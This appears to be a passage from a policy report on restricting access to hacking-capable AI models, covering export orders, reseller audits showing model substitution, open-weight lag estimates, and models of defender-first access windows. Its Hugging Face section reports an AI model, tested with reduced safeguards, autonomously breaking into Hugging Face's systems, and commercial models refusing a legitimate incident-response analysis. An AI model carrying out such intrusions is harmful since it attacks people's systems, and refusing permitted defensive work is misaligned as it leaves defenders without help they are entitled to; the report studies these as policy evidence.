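The restriction ended on 8 July and OpenAI began the public release the next day. Quartz (2026) reported that the administration had approved the release, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described an approval process that involved Lutnick. But a White House official told Axios that no such permission was "required or granted" (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). The official pointed to the executive order of 2 June, under which AI companies voluntarily let the government test their models.

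The official may well have been legally right, but a company that had just watched the government act against Anthropic could hardly treat a request as optional. The denial also left excluded customers worse off, because they couldn't appeal to the government against a decision it said it had never made.

### What excluded governments and firms did

Well before the order, according to The Next Web, euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several EU countries demanded access to Mythos after learning that it had found flaws in systems that European banks and governments use every day. European Commission officials flew to San Francisco in late May to negotiate. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier had told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that once the EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August, the Commission would make sure it got access if needed.

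Those powers apply to Anthropic but can't override an American export order, so after 12 June the Commission had to negotiate with the White House as well.

Much of the response to the order was talk. Within three days the Commission was citing it as another example of why the EU needed technological autonomy (Jones, 2026, *US clampdown on Anthropic models sends EU sovereignty surge into overdrive*). Some European lawmakers spoke of an American "kill switch". French leaders urged their government to speed up its support for Mistral, but The Next Web reported no new money. It is hard to find clear cases of a government spending more on domestic models, or a firm moving to an open-weight model, because of the order.

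One reason may be that building a domestic substitute takes years, while the order lasted less than three weeks. Before the order, the policy writer Anton Leicht predicted in *Cut Off* that American agencies and companies would soon get access to the best models first. He doubted that other countries could solve this by building their own frontier models, and suggested that they offer American firms cheap energy for data centres in return for guaranteed access, and cut off the power if a firm broke its promise. The American government could still order firms to withhold access, but Leicht thought the firms would lobby hard against such an order to protect their investments.

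Companies had even less reason than governments to look for a foreign substitute, since Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's existing models still worked. Greenberg Traurig told clients to find out which of their tools depended on Fable 5 or Mythos 5 and to prepare for controls on other models. Security teams lost more. Camille Stewart Gloster, a cybersecurity consultant, said in Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* that the halt would cut short defenders' early experiments with Mythos.

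After the order, the EU did more to get access to American models than to replace them. In July the Commission issued an action plan on cybersecurity and AI. The plan aims to improve the EU's ability to evaluate models and to set up regular arrangements for secure access to them, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. The Commission is also working on a secure testing platform, due by the end of 2026.

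Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that by September ENISA was testing Mythos 5 for defensive purposes only, without access to the newer Mythos 5.1. Regnier credited the access to constructive collaboration with Anthropic. The threat of the AI Office using its new powers, which began in August, may have helped, but the end of the American order and the long negotiations over terms would explain the timing just as well.

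### Who buys Claude from resellers

Anthropic has tightened its exclusion of China in stages. In September 2025 it barred any company more than half owned by firms based in a country where Claude isn't available, regardless of where the company operates. In April 2026 it began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. Chinese law also prohibits AI services that haven't registered with the authorities, though most small resellers escape punishment.

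Qian (2026), a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, describes the resale market that has grown despite these rules. Developers call the resellers "transfer stations" and pay them in yuan. The customers include professors, students, programmers, hobbyists and businesses, some of which build Claude into their own products or resell it again. Most of these customers seem to want a better tool for their work and have no plans to build a rival model.

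Buyers of resold access usually pay 70–90% less than Anthropic's official rate. A common price is 1 yuan for use that Anthropic would bill at $1, or roughly 14 cents on the dollar. But exclusion can push prices up. In 2025, ChinaTalk's *How to Use Banned US Models in China* found sellers asking 199 yuan a month, about $27, for an official Claude Pro account that cost $20 from Anthropic. A similar subscription on an unofficial mirror site, where customers had no way to check the service, cost 65 yuan, or about $9.

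Resellers can discount Claude partly because intermediaries get it for less than the full price. They can also save money by supplying a cheaper model without telling customers, or make money from their customers' data. Every question and answer passes through the reseller's computers, so the reseller can keep a copy. When a customer uses Claude to write software, the copies can include the company's code and a record of how Claude solved each problem. Such records are useful for distillation, and Chinese developers say that some resellers make more from them than from selling access.

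Qian says nobody has verified whether resellers systematically collect and sell this data. Collections of Claude's answers circulate openly online, but their publishers don't say whether the answers came from resellers, and someone with an ordinary account could also have collected them. Some Chinese developers warn that resellers could use private data for fraud or blackmail, and a few have built their own intermediary services to avoid the risk.

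### The CISPA audit

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) at CISPA, a German centre for information security, checked whether resellers supplied the models they advertised. They started with the published code behind papers from two AI conferences in 2024 and found 92 projects that used commercial language models, 21 of them through at least one unofficial reseller. They then searched for the same resellers in other projects and identified 17 services in total, which researchers had used in 187 papers. Anonymous individuals ran 15 of the 17.

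The team tested three of the 17 services, although Qian writes that it audited all of them. It chose these three because they were popular, publicly accessible and sold a wide range of models. The researchers bought eight models from each service, for a total of 24 products. The models were made by OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek, and none was Claude. The researchers collected the data between September and December 2025.

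The team identified each model by sending it a fixed set of questions and comparing its answers with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 products, or 46%, failed this check. Another three gave answers that were closest to the right model's but still unusually different from them. In tests on models whose identity the team already knew, the method wrongly flagged 3% of those that were correctly labeled. At that rate, it would wrongly flag fewer than one of 24 correctly labeled products on average, so false alarms are unlikely to explain 11 failures.

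Two of the three resellers advertised GPT-5 but returned answers that most resembled GLM-4-9B, a far smaller open-weight model. In four of the 11 failures, however, the closest match was a newer or larger model than the one advertised, perhaps because the reseller had stopped supplying the old one. One reseller apparently supplied the next version of the Gemini model it advertised, but charged about seven times Google's price for the older one.

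Customers who got the right model could still get bad answers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of a set of medical exam questions correctly when the researchers bought it from Google, but only about 37% through each of the three resellers, even though it had passed the identity check at all three. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had reduced how much the model reasoned before answering, to save money. The price buyers paid was unrelated to how much accuracy they lost.

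BazaarLink's *Model Substitution in the Black-Box LLM API Resale Market* (2026) later found much less substitution. It covers 171 reseller products over two weeks in April 2026. Only ten, or 6%, showed any sign of a substituted model, and only two out of 149 did under a stricter rule that required repeated signs. BazaarLink may have a commercial interest in the result, and it made fewer than four checks per product on average. But CISPA's figure comes from only three sellers, and the market may have improved between the two studies. Zhang and colleagues mention that some resellers had begun to advertise verified models and that independent websites now offer to test them. It's reasonable to conclude that substitution happens, but not that the 46% applies to the whole market.

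For Claude in particular, the evidence is mostly customers' complaints that the model sometimes seems "dumbed-down" on difficult tasks. They can rarely prove it.

The CISPA study also gives a reason to doubt that exclusion created all of this trade. The resellers also sold DeepSeek's models, which Chinese customers could get from DeepSeek itself. Some buyers presumably like having every model in one place and paying in their own currency. With discounts of up to 90%, many people would probably keep using resellers even if Anthropic started selling in China.

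### Whether anyone resold Mythos

No resale of access to Mythos has been confirmed. Albergotti's source alleged that a China-linked group had used the model, but not that it had bought access from a reseller. The Discord group that reached Mythos Preview in April got in through a contractor. An advertisement offering Mythos wouldn't prove that the seller had access, because sellers who pass off a small open-weight model as GPT-5 could also pass one off as Mythos.

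Resellers would also have found Mythos much harder to supply. Only about 200 organisations had access by June, and Anthropic had vetted each of them. Ordinary Claude accounts are far more plentiful, and Qian says that when Anthropic closes the ones behind a transfer station, its operators can restart within hours. Anthropic sees the intermediary but not the customer. Anthropic spokesman Michael Aciman says in *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* that the company uses identity checks and other detection systems, which it keeps changing, and has worked to disrupt these networks.

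Fable 5 was easier to resell, since anyone in a supported country could open an account. During the June order nobody could resell it, because Anthropic had switched it off for everyone. If Anthropic had been able to check passports and had kept only Americans connected, an American's account could still have served a customer in Shanghai. The complete shutdown kept foreigners out more effectively than a ban on foreigners alone would have, but it also cut off every legitimate user.

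## How quickly substitutes arrive, and whom restriction delays

In June 2026, the month the US government cut foreigners off from Fable 5, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model about as good at hacking as the best closed models had been in February. Someone who could wait a few months didn't need a leak or a reseller, because another developer would probably publish a similar model.

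Researchers have measured several times how long substitutes take to arrive, but they know much less about whom restriction delays. A restriction that delays hospitals by a year and a foreign intelligence service by a month could do more harm than good.

### How far open-weight models lag

The comparison with February comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding flaws, giving each model five attempts per task. It also had the models attack simulated company networks. Breaking into one of these completely takes 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours.

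GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. On the networks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. CAISI, the AI testing centre in the US Commerce Department, also judged GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 at hacking and weaker than newer models such as Opus 4.8.

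The simulated networks had nobody defending them and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that does well on them might fail against a well-run company. AISI also made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. At the developers' advertised prices, a long run on a network cost about $85 with either Opus model, compared with $46 for the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, also open-weight. An attacker who can manage with a weaker model can therefore afford many more attempts.

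The difference in ability that a lag of a few months represents depends on how fast models are improving. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking task the best models could complete four times out of five was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four months ahead can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long, and one seven months ahead about 2.8 times as long. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend, so a lag of a few months behind them meant a larger difference in ability than before.

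In October, Lee and Barry (2026), writing for the research group Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimated that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Z.ai had also let defenders use its model first. In August it gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), and by mid-October Epoch was listing it as an open-weight model. GLM-5.3 beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in a test of finding known vulnerabilities, but trailed them at writing exploits. Fable 5 passes many cybersecurity requests to a weaker model, so its lower score at finding vulnerabilities may reflect its safeguards more than its ability.

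The lag is shorter for general ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index that puts models from different years on one scale, and counts the days since a closed model on public sale first scored as high as each open-weight model. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, but this lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months for general ability between January and May 2026.

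| Estimate | Ability tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, models from early to mid 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | about 3 months |

General ability is a poor guide to hacking ability. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's index when its weights came out in July. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, reports that it was significantly worse at hacking than the leading models. It scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

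The measured lag also depends on the choice of test. Developers can train on published test questions, or on questions like them, which they can't do with private ones. *How far behind are open models?* compares public and private tests and finds that the public ones understate the lag of open models by almost half. It also suggests that private tests might overstate the lag, because people who want to keep their questions secret tend to run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, some of which run the models badly.

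All these figures measure the time from one release to another. Developers have their models before they release them, so open-weight models are further behind the leading laboratories' unreleased models than this. Many people also can't use an open-weight model on the day its weights come out. Few hospitals could have run the original Kimi K3 on their own computers, so most that wanted to keep their data in-house would have had to wait for a smaller model. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a home graphics card matched the best closed models within a year.

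### When an open-weight model caught up with Mythos

In June 2026 the best open-weight model matched Opus 4.6 but had not made the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made that spring. AISI warned that its results couldn't predict whether open-weight models would do so. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* was therefore premature in arguing that governments could no longer restrict powerful hacking tools to trustworthy users because freely available models were catching up.

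They did so in the autumn. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) describes tests on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the earlier ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to do about as well as Mythos 5. Neither model could complete AISI's hardest network. Moonshot had published the weights 148 days after Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to its approved users, and 211 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

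The experts had forecast this fairly well. In May, Anthropic's Dario Amodei put China six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that Andrew Strait, an AISI official, suggested in June that the lag was five to seven months. If Mythos 5 is at least as good at hacking as Mythos Preview was, restricting the Preview kept that level of ability from the general public for about seven months. Anthropic had released better models by November, so its approved users were still ahead.

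### Whether restricting Mythos hurried its rivals

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones show no sign that developers rushed to copy Mythos because they couldn't have it. A rush should have made open-weight models catch up faster in hacking than in other skills after April 2026, but the estimates suggest the opposite. In October the lag in hacking was six to seven months, longer than any recent estimate for general ability, and in December AISI thought it had "broadly held" since July. Lags of a few months also predate Mythos. On Raschka's index, Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind the closed models when Meta published it in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025. Each of these estimates uses different tests, so they could miss a small effect.

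Kimi K3.1 Pro is better evidence, because Moonshot tried to make it worse at hacking. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training so that the open release wouldn't advance the hacking capabilities anyone could download. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version still solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version without these cuts and 33.3% for the original Kimi K3.

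The cuts took away less than a fifth of the improvement. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training on hundreds of kinds of task, including coding. Most of its hacking skill probably came from this general training, as Anthropic thought Mythos's had. Moonshot wanted a model that could compete at programming, and would have wanted one even if Anthropic had sold Mythos to everybody.

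The cuts also did little to limit what the public could get. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, scored 85.7% on the same test, according to Moonshot, so an attacker could use that instead. Anyone with K3.1 Pro's weights may also be able to train it on the missing material. AISI found K3.1 Pro comparable to Mythos 5 even with the cuts. The cuts would have had more effect if other developers of open models had made similar ones.

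Distillation is different because it depends on getting answers from the original model. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with the model. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. The numbers show a serious effort, but they don't show how much of Claude's ability the developers obtained or how long they would have taken to reach the same point without distillation.

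Anthropic had already barred all three companies from using Claude when they copied it, but the ban probably wasn't why they did so. A company with an ordinary account would have had the same commercial motive to distil the model and could have done it more easily. Restricting Mythos to a few dozen organisations made distillation much harder, because a copier would have needed millions of answers from a model with few users. The restriction may therefore have slowed Anthropic's rivals a little, and may be one reason open-weight models lag further behind in hacking than in other skills.

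### How much help the smaller models needed

A substitute also doesn't need to match everything Mythos can do. If a small public model can find the same flaws, withholding Mythos protects nobody from that capability.

Soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, AISLE, a start-up that uses AI to find software flaws, showed small, cheap models the pieces of code that contained some of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. All eight models it tested spotted a serious flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. The smallest used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. AISLE concluded that the system around a model, which decides where to look and checks the results, matters more than the model itself. AISLE sells such a system, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion.

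The test left out most of the work, because AISLE had already found the right piece of code. Mythos had searched whole programs with millions of lines, nearly all harmless. A small model could examine every piece in turn, perhaps cheaply, but it would also raise false alarms that someone would have to sort through. A model that flags all code as dangerous would pass AISLE's test perfectly. The test makes it unlikely that only Mythos could understand these flaws, but it doesn't show that a small model could have found them unaided or turned them into attacks.

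Attackers sometimes get the same kind of help from defenders. Open-source developers often publish a fix in their code before the update reaches users, and the fix shows where the flaw is. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.3 on Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. For six Firefox releases, the model turned such fixes into working attacks that needed only one click from the victim, for roughly $1,000 each.

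These were complete attacks on a major browser by a model anyone could download. So an open-weight model that is six months behind at finding flaws may not be behind at all at exploiting flaws that somebody else has found and fixed. Each fix that Mozilla made with Mythos protects users once they install it, but until then it could guide an attacker with a weaker model.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

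Defenders can use open-weight models too, and sometimes closed ones are no use to them. In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into parts of its systems. Commey recounts that the company's response team had records of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker and wanted to use AI agents to work out what had happened.

The team first tried leading models from commercial providers, which it didn't name. Analysing the attack required giving the models the attacker's commands and exploits, and they refused. Hugging Face thought the providers' safeguards had misclassified its evidence as an attempt to attack someone. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers and completed the analysis, identifying which passwords and keys the attacker had obtained. Running the model itself also let the team avoid sending sensitive evidence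 to another company during the break-in.

The attacker turned out to be an OpenAI model. OpenAI had been testing its hacking ability with reduced safeguards, and in August the company named an internal research model, IM1, as the main cause. So nobody outside OpenAI could use the attacking model, while safeguards meant to stop criminals kept the victim from using commercial models.

In this case, restriction did disarm the defenders for a time. An open-weight model was one possible solution, but a provider could also have lifted its safeguards for a response team whose identity it had checked in advance. Commey suggests such an emergency arrangement, with a separate workspace for each incident and a record of everything the team does. Hugging Face wanted providers to keep their safeguards, and recommended that defenders have a tested model of their own ready in case a hosted one refuses.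 Nobody has measured how often such refusals happen or how long they delay people.

GLM-5.2 was useful to Hugging Face partly because it followed instructions, and it would also follow a criminal's. SaferAI, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that the model refused none of the offensive hacking tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. In August, Axios reported that researchers at the security company Dream had found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

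### Attackers and defenders wait for different lengths of time

Commey's model separates sophisticated attackers, opportunistic attackers and defenders. Sophisticated attackers, such as governments and organised criminals, have several ways to get substitutes for a restricted capability. Opportunistic attackers use whatever is easy to get. Defenders range from large companies to volunteers who maintain one small program, and most of them lack the options that sophisticated attackers have.

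In the model, sophisticated attackers and defenders each obtain an adequate substitute at their own rate while a restriction lasts. In the main example, the rate is 0.95 a year for attackers, an average wait of about 12.6 months, and 0.70 a year for defenders, an average wait of about 17 months. The chance of having found a substitute after a year is 61% for an attacker and 50% for a defender.

If the developer had published the model at the start, both the defender and the attacker would have had the capability from the first day. Publication would therefore have raised the defender's chance of having it after a year by 50 percentage points, and the attacker's by 39. Whatever the rates at which the two groups find substitutes, the slower group loses more from the restriction, so a restriction aimed at skilled attackers can hold back defenders more than the attackers.

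That argument about who gains more from release isn't enough to justify releasing the capability, largely because of opportunistic attackers. They have almost no other way to get it, so publication gives them nearly all of it at once. A restriction that barely hinders an intelligence service could still stop thousands of ordinary criminals.

Attackers might also get more use out of the model than defenders do. In one of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the model is worth five times as much to attackers. After a year, publication has added slightly more to attackers' capability than to defenders', even though restriction would have delayed attackers less. If defenders find substitutes faster, the argument reverses, because restriction then delays attackers more. With rates of 1.5 a year for defenders and 0.2 for attackers, publication adds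 nearly four times as much to attackers' capability as to defenders'.

Commey's reasoning supports release most strongly when a hostile government already has an equally good model. Restricting the original then does not hold that government back, though it may still stop less capable attackers. David Lindner guessed that China already had Mythos. If he was right, the case for restricting it is weaker as a defense against China, but not against everyone else.

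Commey also compares four policies: permanent restriction, a defender-first window, publishing the weights with safeguards trained in, and publishing them with hardly any. Skilled attackers can remove trained-in safeguards, but the safeguards may still deter casual attackers. In the main example, a defender-first window of 1.72 years does best, narrowly ahead of immediate publication with safeguards. That figure shouldn't be taken as a recommended length, partly because the calculation capped the window at two years.

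The ranking changes easily. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, publication with safeguards came first in 43.6% of cases, the window in 31.3%, permanent restriction in 18.3% and publication with few safeguards in 6.8%. When Commey narrowed the range of assumptions, permanent restriction came first in only 7.7% of cases, and when he widened it, 32.3%. These percentages depend on which numbers Commey chose to try and aren't the odds that a policy is right. Each policy came first under some assumptions, so someone who favours one should be able to say which assumptions about attackers and defenders make it the best.

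### Whether a head start is long enough

For a defender-first window to work, an approved defender has to use the model to put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the window closes. Let m be the rate at which defenders do this, s the rate at which attackers find substitutes and t the length of the window in years. The chance of success is then

P = m/(m+s) × (1 − e^(−(m+s)t))

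The first part is the chance that the defender would finish before the attacker if the window never closed. The second is the chance that at least one of them finishes before the window closes.

| Defender's average time | Attacker's average time | Window | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---:|
| 4.8 months (m = 2.5) | 12.6 months (s = 0.95) | 3 months | 0.42 |
| 4.8 months (m = 2.5) | 5 months (s = 2.4) | 3 months | 0.36 |
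| 2 years (m = 0.5) | 3 months (s = 4) | 1 year | 0.11 |

The rates in the first row come from Commey's main example. The second row assumes that attackers find a substitute after five months on average, which is within AISI's estimate of the lag. Commey warns against treating that lag as the attackers' waiting time. A government that steals the model may have it on the first day, while a gang without enough computing power may need much longer than the lag to use published weights.

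In the first row, defenders fail mostly because they run out of time. The window has a 42% chance of closing before either side finishes, while an attacker has a 16% chance of finishing first. In the last row, a longer window would hardly help, because the defenders are so slow that even with unlimited time they would finish first in only one race in nine.

Making defenders faster helps more than giving them longer. In the first row, doubling the window to six months raises the chance of success from 0.42 to 0.60, while doubling the defenders' speed raises it to 0.65. The difference is larger in the second row, where the longer window gives 0.47 and the faster defenders give 0.57. Commey therefore suggests that the end of a window should depend on what defenders have done, such as how many patches they have tested and how much of the exposed software they cover, rather than on a fixed date.

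Nobody has measured m, but Project Glasswing gives some idea of it. Mozilla, which ships its own updates, fixed flaws much faster than the volunteers who maintain open-source software, so it had a much better chance of benefiting from the same window.

In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house that checks vulnerabilities found with AI, ranks them and passes them to the government bodies and critical industries that need to act. It could help some of the slower defenders respond faster, but the announcement gave no figures for how quickly vulnerabilities had been fixed.

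Defenders may also slow down as vulnerability reports pile up. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Nathan Lambert (2026), an AI researcher who writes about open models, describes a wave of critical vulnerabilities that October, nicknamed "Black October". He cites a report that the specialists who respond to attacks were overstretched. Lambert took this partly as a sign that the system was working, since more people and money were going into repairs, but he also expected the number of new vulnerabilities to keep rising for a long time. If it does, a window that would have been long enough in April could be too short by the next spring.

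### More approved users, more possible leaks

The formula assumes that approved defenders never leak the model. If, for illustration, each approved organisation instead has an independent 1% chance of leaking it in any year, the chance of at least one leak is about 39% a year with 50 organisations and about 99% with 500. Over three months, the chance is about 12% with 50 organisations and 72% with 500.

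Wider access could lower each defender's chance of being protected in time, because these leaks add to the attackers' other routes. In the worst case, every leak would reach a skilled attacker immediately. With Commey's main rates and a three-month window, each defender's chance would then be about 0.40 with 50 organisations and 0.26 with 500. But about 130 organisations would be protected in time instead of 20, because ten times as many would be taking part.

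Everyone outside the programme would have less time to prepare, because the attackers' average wait would fall from about eight months to two. Whether to admit 500 organisations therefore depends on whom they protect. Admitting ten more makers of widely used software could protect millions of outsiders, while admitting ten more companies that only scan their own systems would protect those companies and add to the risk for everyone else.

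Real leaks are probably less harmful than this. The Discord group doesn't seem to have attacked anyone, and a provider can cut off a leaked account once it notices the leak. The chances of a leak aren't independent either, since many organisations use the same contractors. Some organisations are also far more careful than others, so a gatekeeper that checks applicants' security could admit more of them at the same overall risk.

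Commey's model leaves out several other things that matter. It assumes that patches work and that attackers learn nothing from them, although GLM-5.3 built attacks out of Firefox's fixes. It treats a substitute as either adequate or not, so it cannot represent an AI model that can write an exploit once someone has shown it the flaw. It also assumes that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently, but a new open-weight model gives both of them one on the same day, as Kimi K3.1 Pro roughly did in November. Such releases reduce the attackers' lead, though defenders may take longer to put the new model to use.

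The model also leaves out resentment at being excluded. Admitting more people might ease that resentment, so that fewer outsiders seek access, which would offset some of the extra risk of leaks.

Resentment would make little difference over a short window. Even if it doubled the rate at which attackers found substitutes, from 0.95 to 1.9 a year, the chance of success in a three-month window would fall only from 0.42 to 0.38. Over a year it would fall from 0.70 to 0.56. The people most likely to resent being excluded are mostly researchers, hobbyists and companies with no wish to attack anyone. But if they publish what they build, as EleutherAI did after OpenAI withheld GPT-3, they can still help attackers. A gatekeeper therefore has more reason to worry about resentment if it plans to keep the restriction for years.

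## Choosing who gets in: committees, lotteries and verification

People denied access to something valuable may resent it less if they had a fair chance of getting it. Drug companies have tried to give patients that chance through lotteries and an independent committee, mostly because they had too few doses. AI developers can serve far more customers than a drug company with one factory, and they screen applicants mainly to keep out anyone who might use a model to attack somebody.

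### Lotteries for Betaseron and the protease inhibitors

In July 1993 the FDA approved Betaseron for multiple sclerosis. In a trial of 372 patients, those on the higher dose averaged 0.84 relapses a year, compared with 1.27 on placebo. The manufacturer, Berlex, couldn't make enough for everyone who qualified. Tens of thousands of patients registered through their doctors, and a computer put them in random order. Berlex supplied them in that order as production grew, so those near the end waited longer but weren't refused for good.

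Serving patients in the order they applied would have favoured those whose doctors heard the news first. Ranking them by need would have been difficult, because relapses are hard to predict and doctors have a reason to exaggerate their own patients' need. The lottery avoided both problems, but it didn't help people who couldn't pay about $10,000 a year for the drug.

The companies that held lotteries for protease inhibitors in 1995 selected patients by both need and chance. They limited entry to people whose helper T cell counts had fallen below a set level, then drew names. HIV can become resistant to a drug if treatment is interrupted, so each winner needed a continuing supply. A company therefore had to offer fewer places than its first batch of pills could cover.

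### Johnson & Johnson's committee

Johnson & Johnson set up its committee with New York University in 2015, the year after the campaign for Josh Hardy. Arthur Caplan, who had defended Chimerix in that dispute, led the committee. Its ten members were doctors, ethicists and patient advocates, some from outside the United States.

The committee began with daratumumab, a drug for multiple myeloma, which is a blood cancer. The FDA approved the drug that November. A patient's doctor applied to Janssen, Johnson & Johnson's drug division, and Janssen's doctors checked whether the patient could join a trial or take another treatment. The committee then saw the medical facts without the patient's name. It considered dozens of requests and supported most, but Janssen made the final decision.

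Because names were removed, a photogenic child with a large following had no advantage. Removing names couldn't help patients whose doctors never applied, and the committee did not control how much of the drug Janssen made.

### The Zolgensma lottery

Zolgensma is a gene therapy for spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Without treatment, most babies with the severe form die or need permanent help with breathing by age two. A single infusion cost about $2.1 million in the United States when the FDA approved it in 2019.

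From January 2020, the manufacturer, Novartis, gave away up to 100 doses a year to children under two in countries that had not yet approved the therapy. Doctors applied for their patients, and Novartis drew names every two weeks. The company said its manufacturing capacity was limited and that ethicists had advised it to treat eligible children equally, regardless of where they lived or how ill they were.

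SMA Europe, a federation of patients' groups, and the British group TreatSMA objected to that equality, arguing that a draw ignored urgent need. Some children could already get another treatment, Spinraza, while others had none. Lost nerve cells don't grow back, so a child who lost several draws might gain less from winning a later one. A child close to the age limit also had few draws left. Betaseron patients who drew high numbers lost time too, but they usually had much more time left.

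Novartis could have put the children with no other treatment first and drawn lots among them, much as the companies did with protease inhibitors. Someone would then have had to decide whether a sicker child should come before a healthier one who might benefit more. Novartis avoided that decision by using its lottery. Publicity also didn't affect a child's chances in the lottery. It had mattered a great deal a few months earlier, when Belgians raised about €1.9 million by text message to buy Zolgensma for one baby.

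### Anthropic's cyber and life sciences programmes

In April 2026 Anthropic chose about 50 organisations to use Mythos Preview. By December a freelance researcher with a $20-a-month Claude plan could apply to use its successor, though using it cost extra. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program now has three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.2. Users approved for higher tiers face fewer blocks.

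| Tier | Who may apply | Main evidence | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals who do security work | Identity, a description of the work, secure accounts | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations that carry out authorised test attacks | Expertise or accreditation, staff background checks, stricter account security | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
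| Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems such as power grids | Authority to test them, and work that Red Team Access still blocks | 25 | None |

An individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number.

Red Team Access requires much more. An established testing company can qualify with a recognised accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller company with neither needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and recent evidence of work for a client. Small companies can therefore qualify without an expensive accreditation, but a new one has to wait a year, however skilled its staff are.

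Anthropic decides on the first two tiers itself, but it and the US government together review every application for Specialized Access. A European company's access to help with testing power grids may therefore depend on the US government's view of the company, and the June order showed that this government was willing to cut off foreigners' access.

An applicant that qualifies only for a lower tier can use it while Anthropic reviews the rest of the application. Anyone refused can apply again after seven days, preferably with better evidence. Anthropic doesn't describe a way to appeal to someone who didn't make the original decision. Its identity-verification page mentions using stored records to review an appeal, but a dispute over someone's identity is narrower than a dispute over whether their work qualifies.

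Anthropic can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. It can also remove users who serve customers through the programme without separate approval. Anthropic's rules include no figures for applications, approvals or refusals.

The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed reasons for refusal. Under those rules, the company considered whether someone might divert the model's abilities or a government might force an organisation to hand over access. It was also more cautious about organisations that mainly served military, intelligence or police customers. The December version gives applicants more detail about what to submit but omits this list, so a refused applicant can't tell from it whether Anthropic objected to its country or its customers.

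Much less is public about admission for biologists. In August, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* said the company was setting up a programme with the US government and had enrolled its first participants. Anthropic was still limiting most biologists and chemists to its less powerful Opus models. On its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, Anthropic now invites researchers to apply to the Life Sciences Verification Program. The page doesn't state what evidence they need, how long a decision takes, how to appeal, why Anthropic might remove them or how many participants there are.

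### OpenAI's cyber programme

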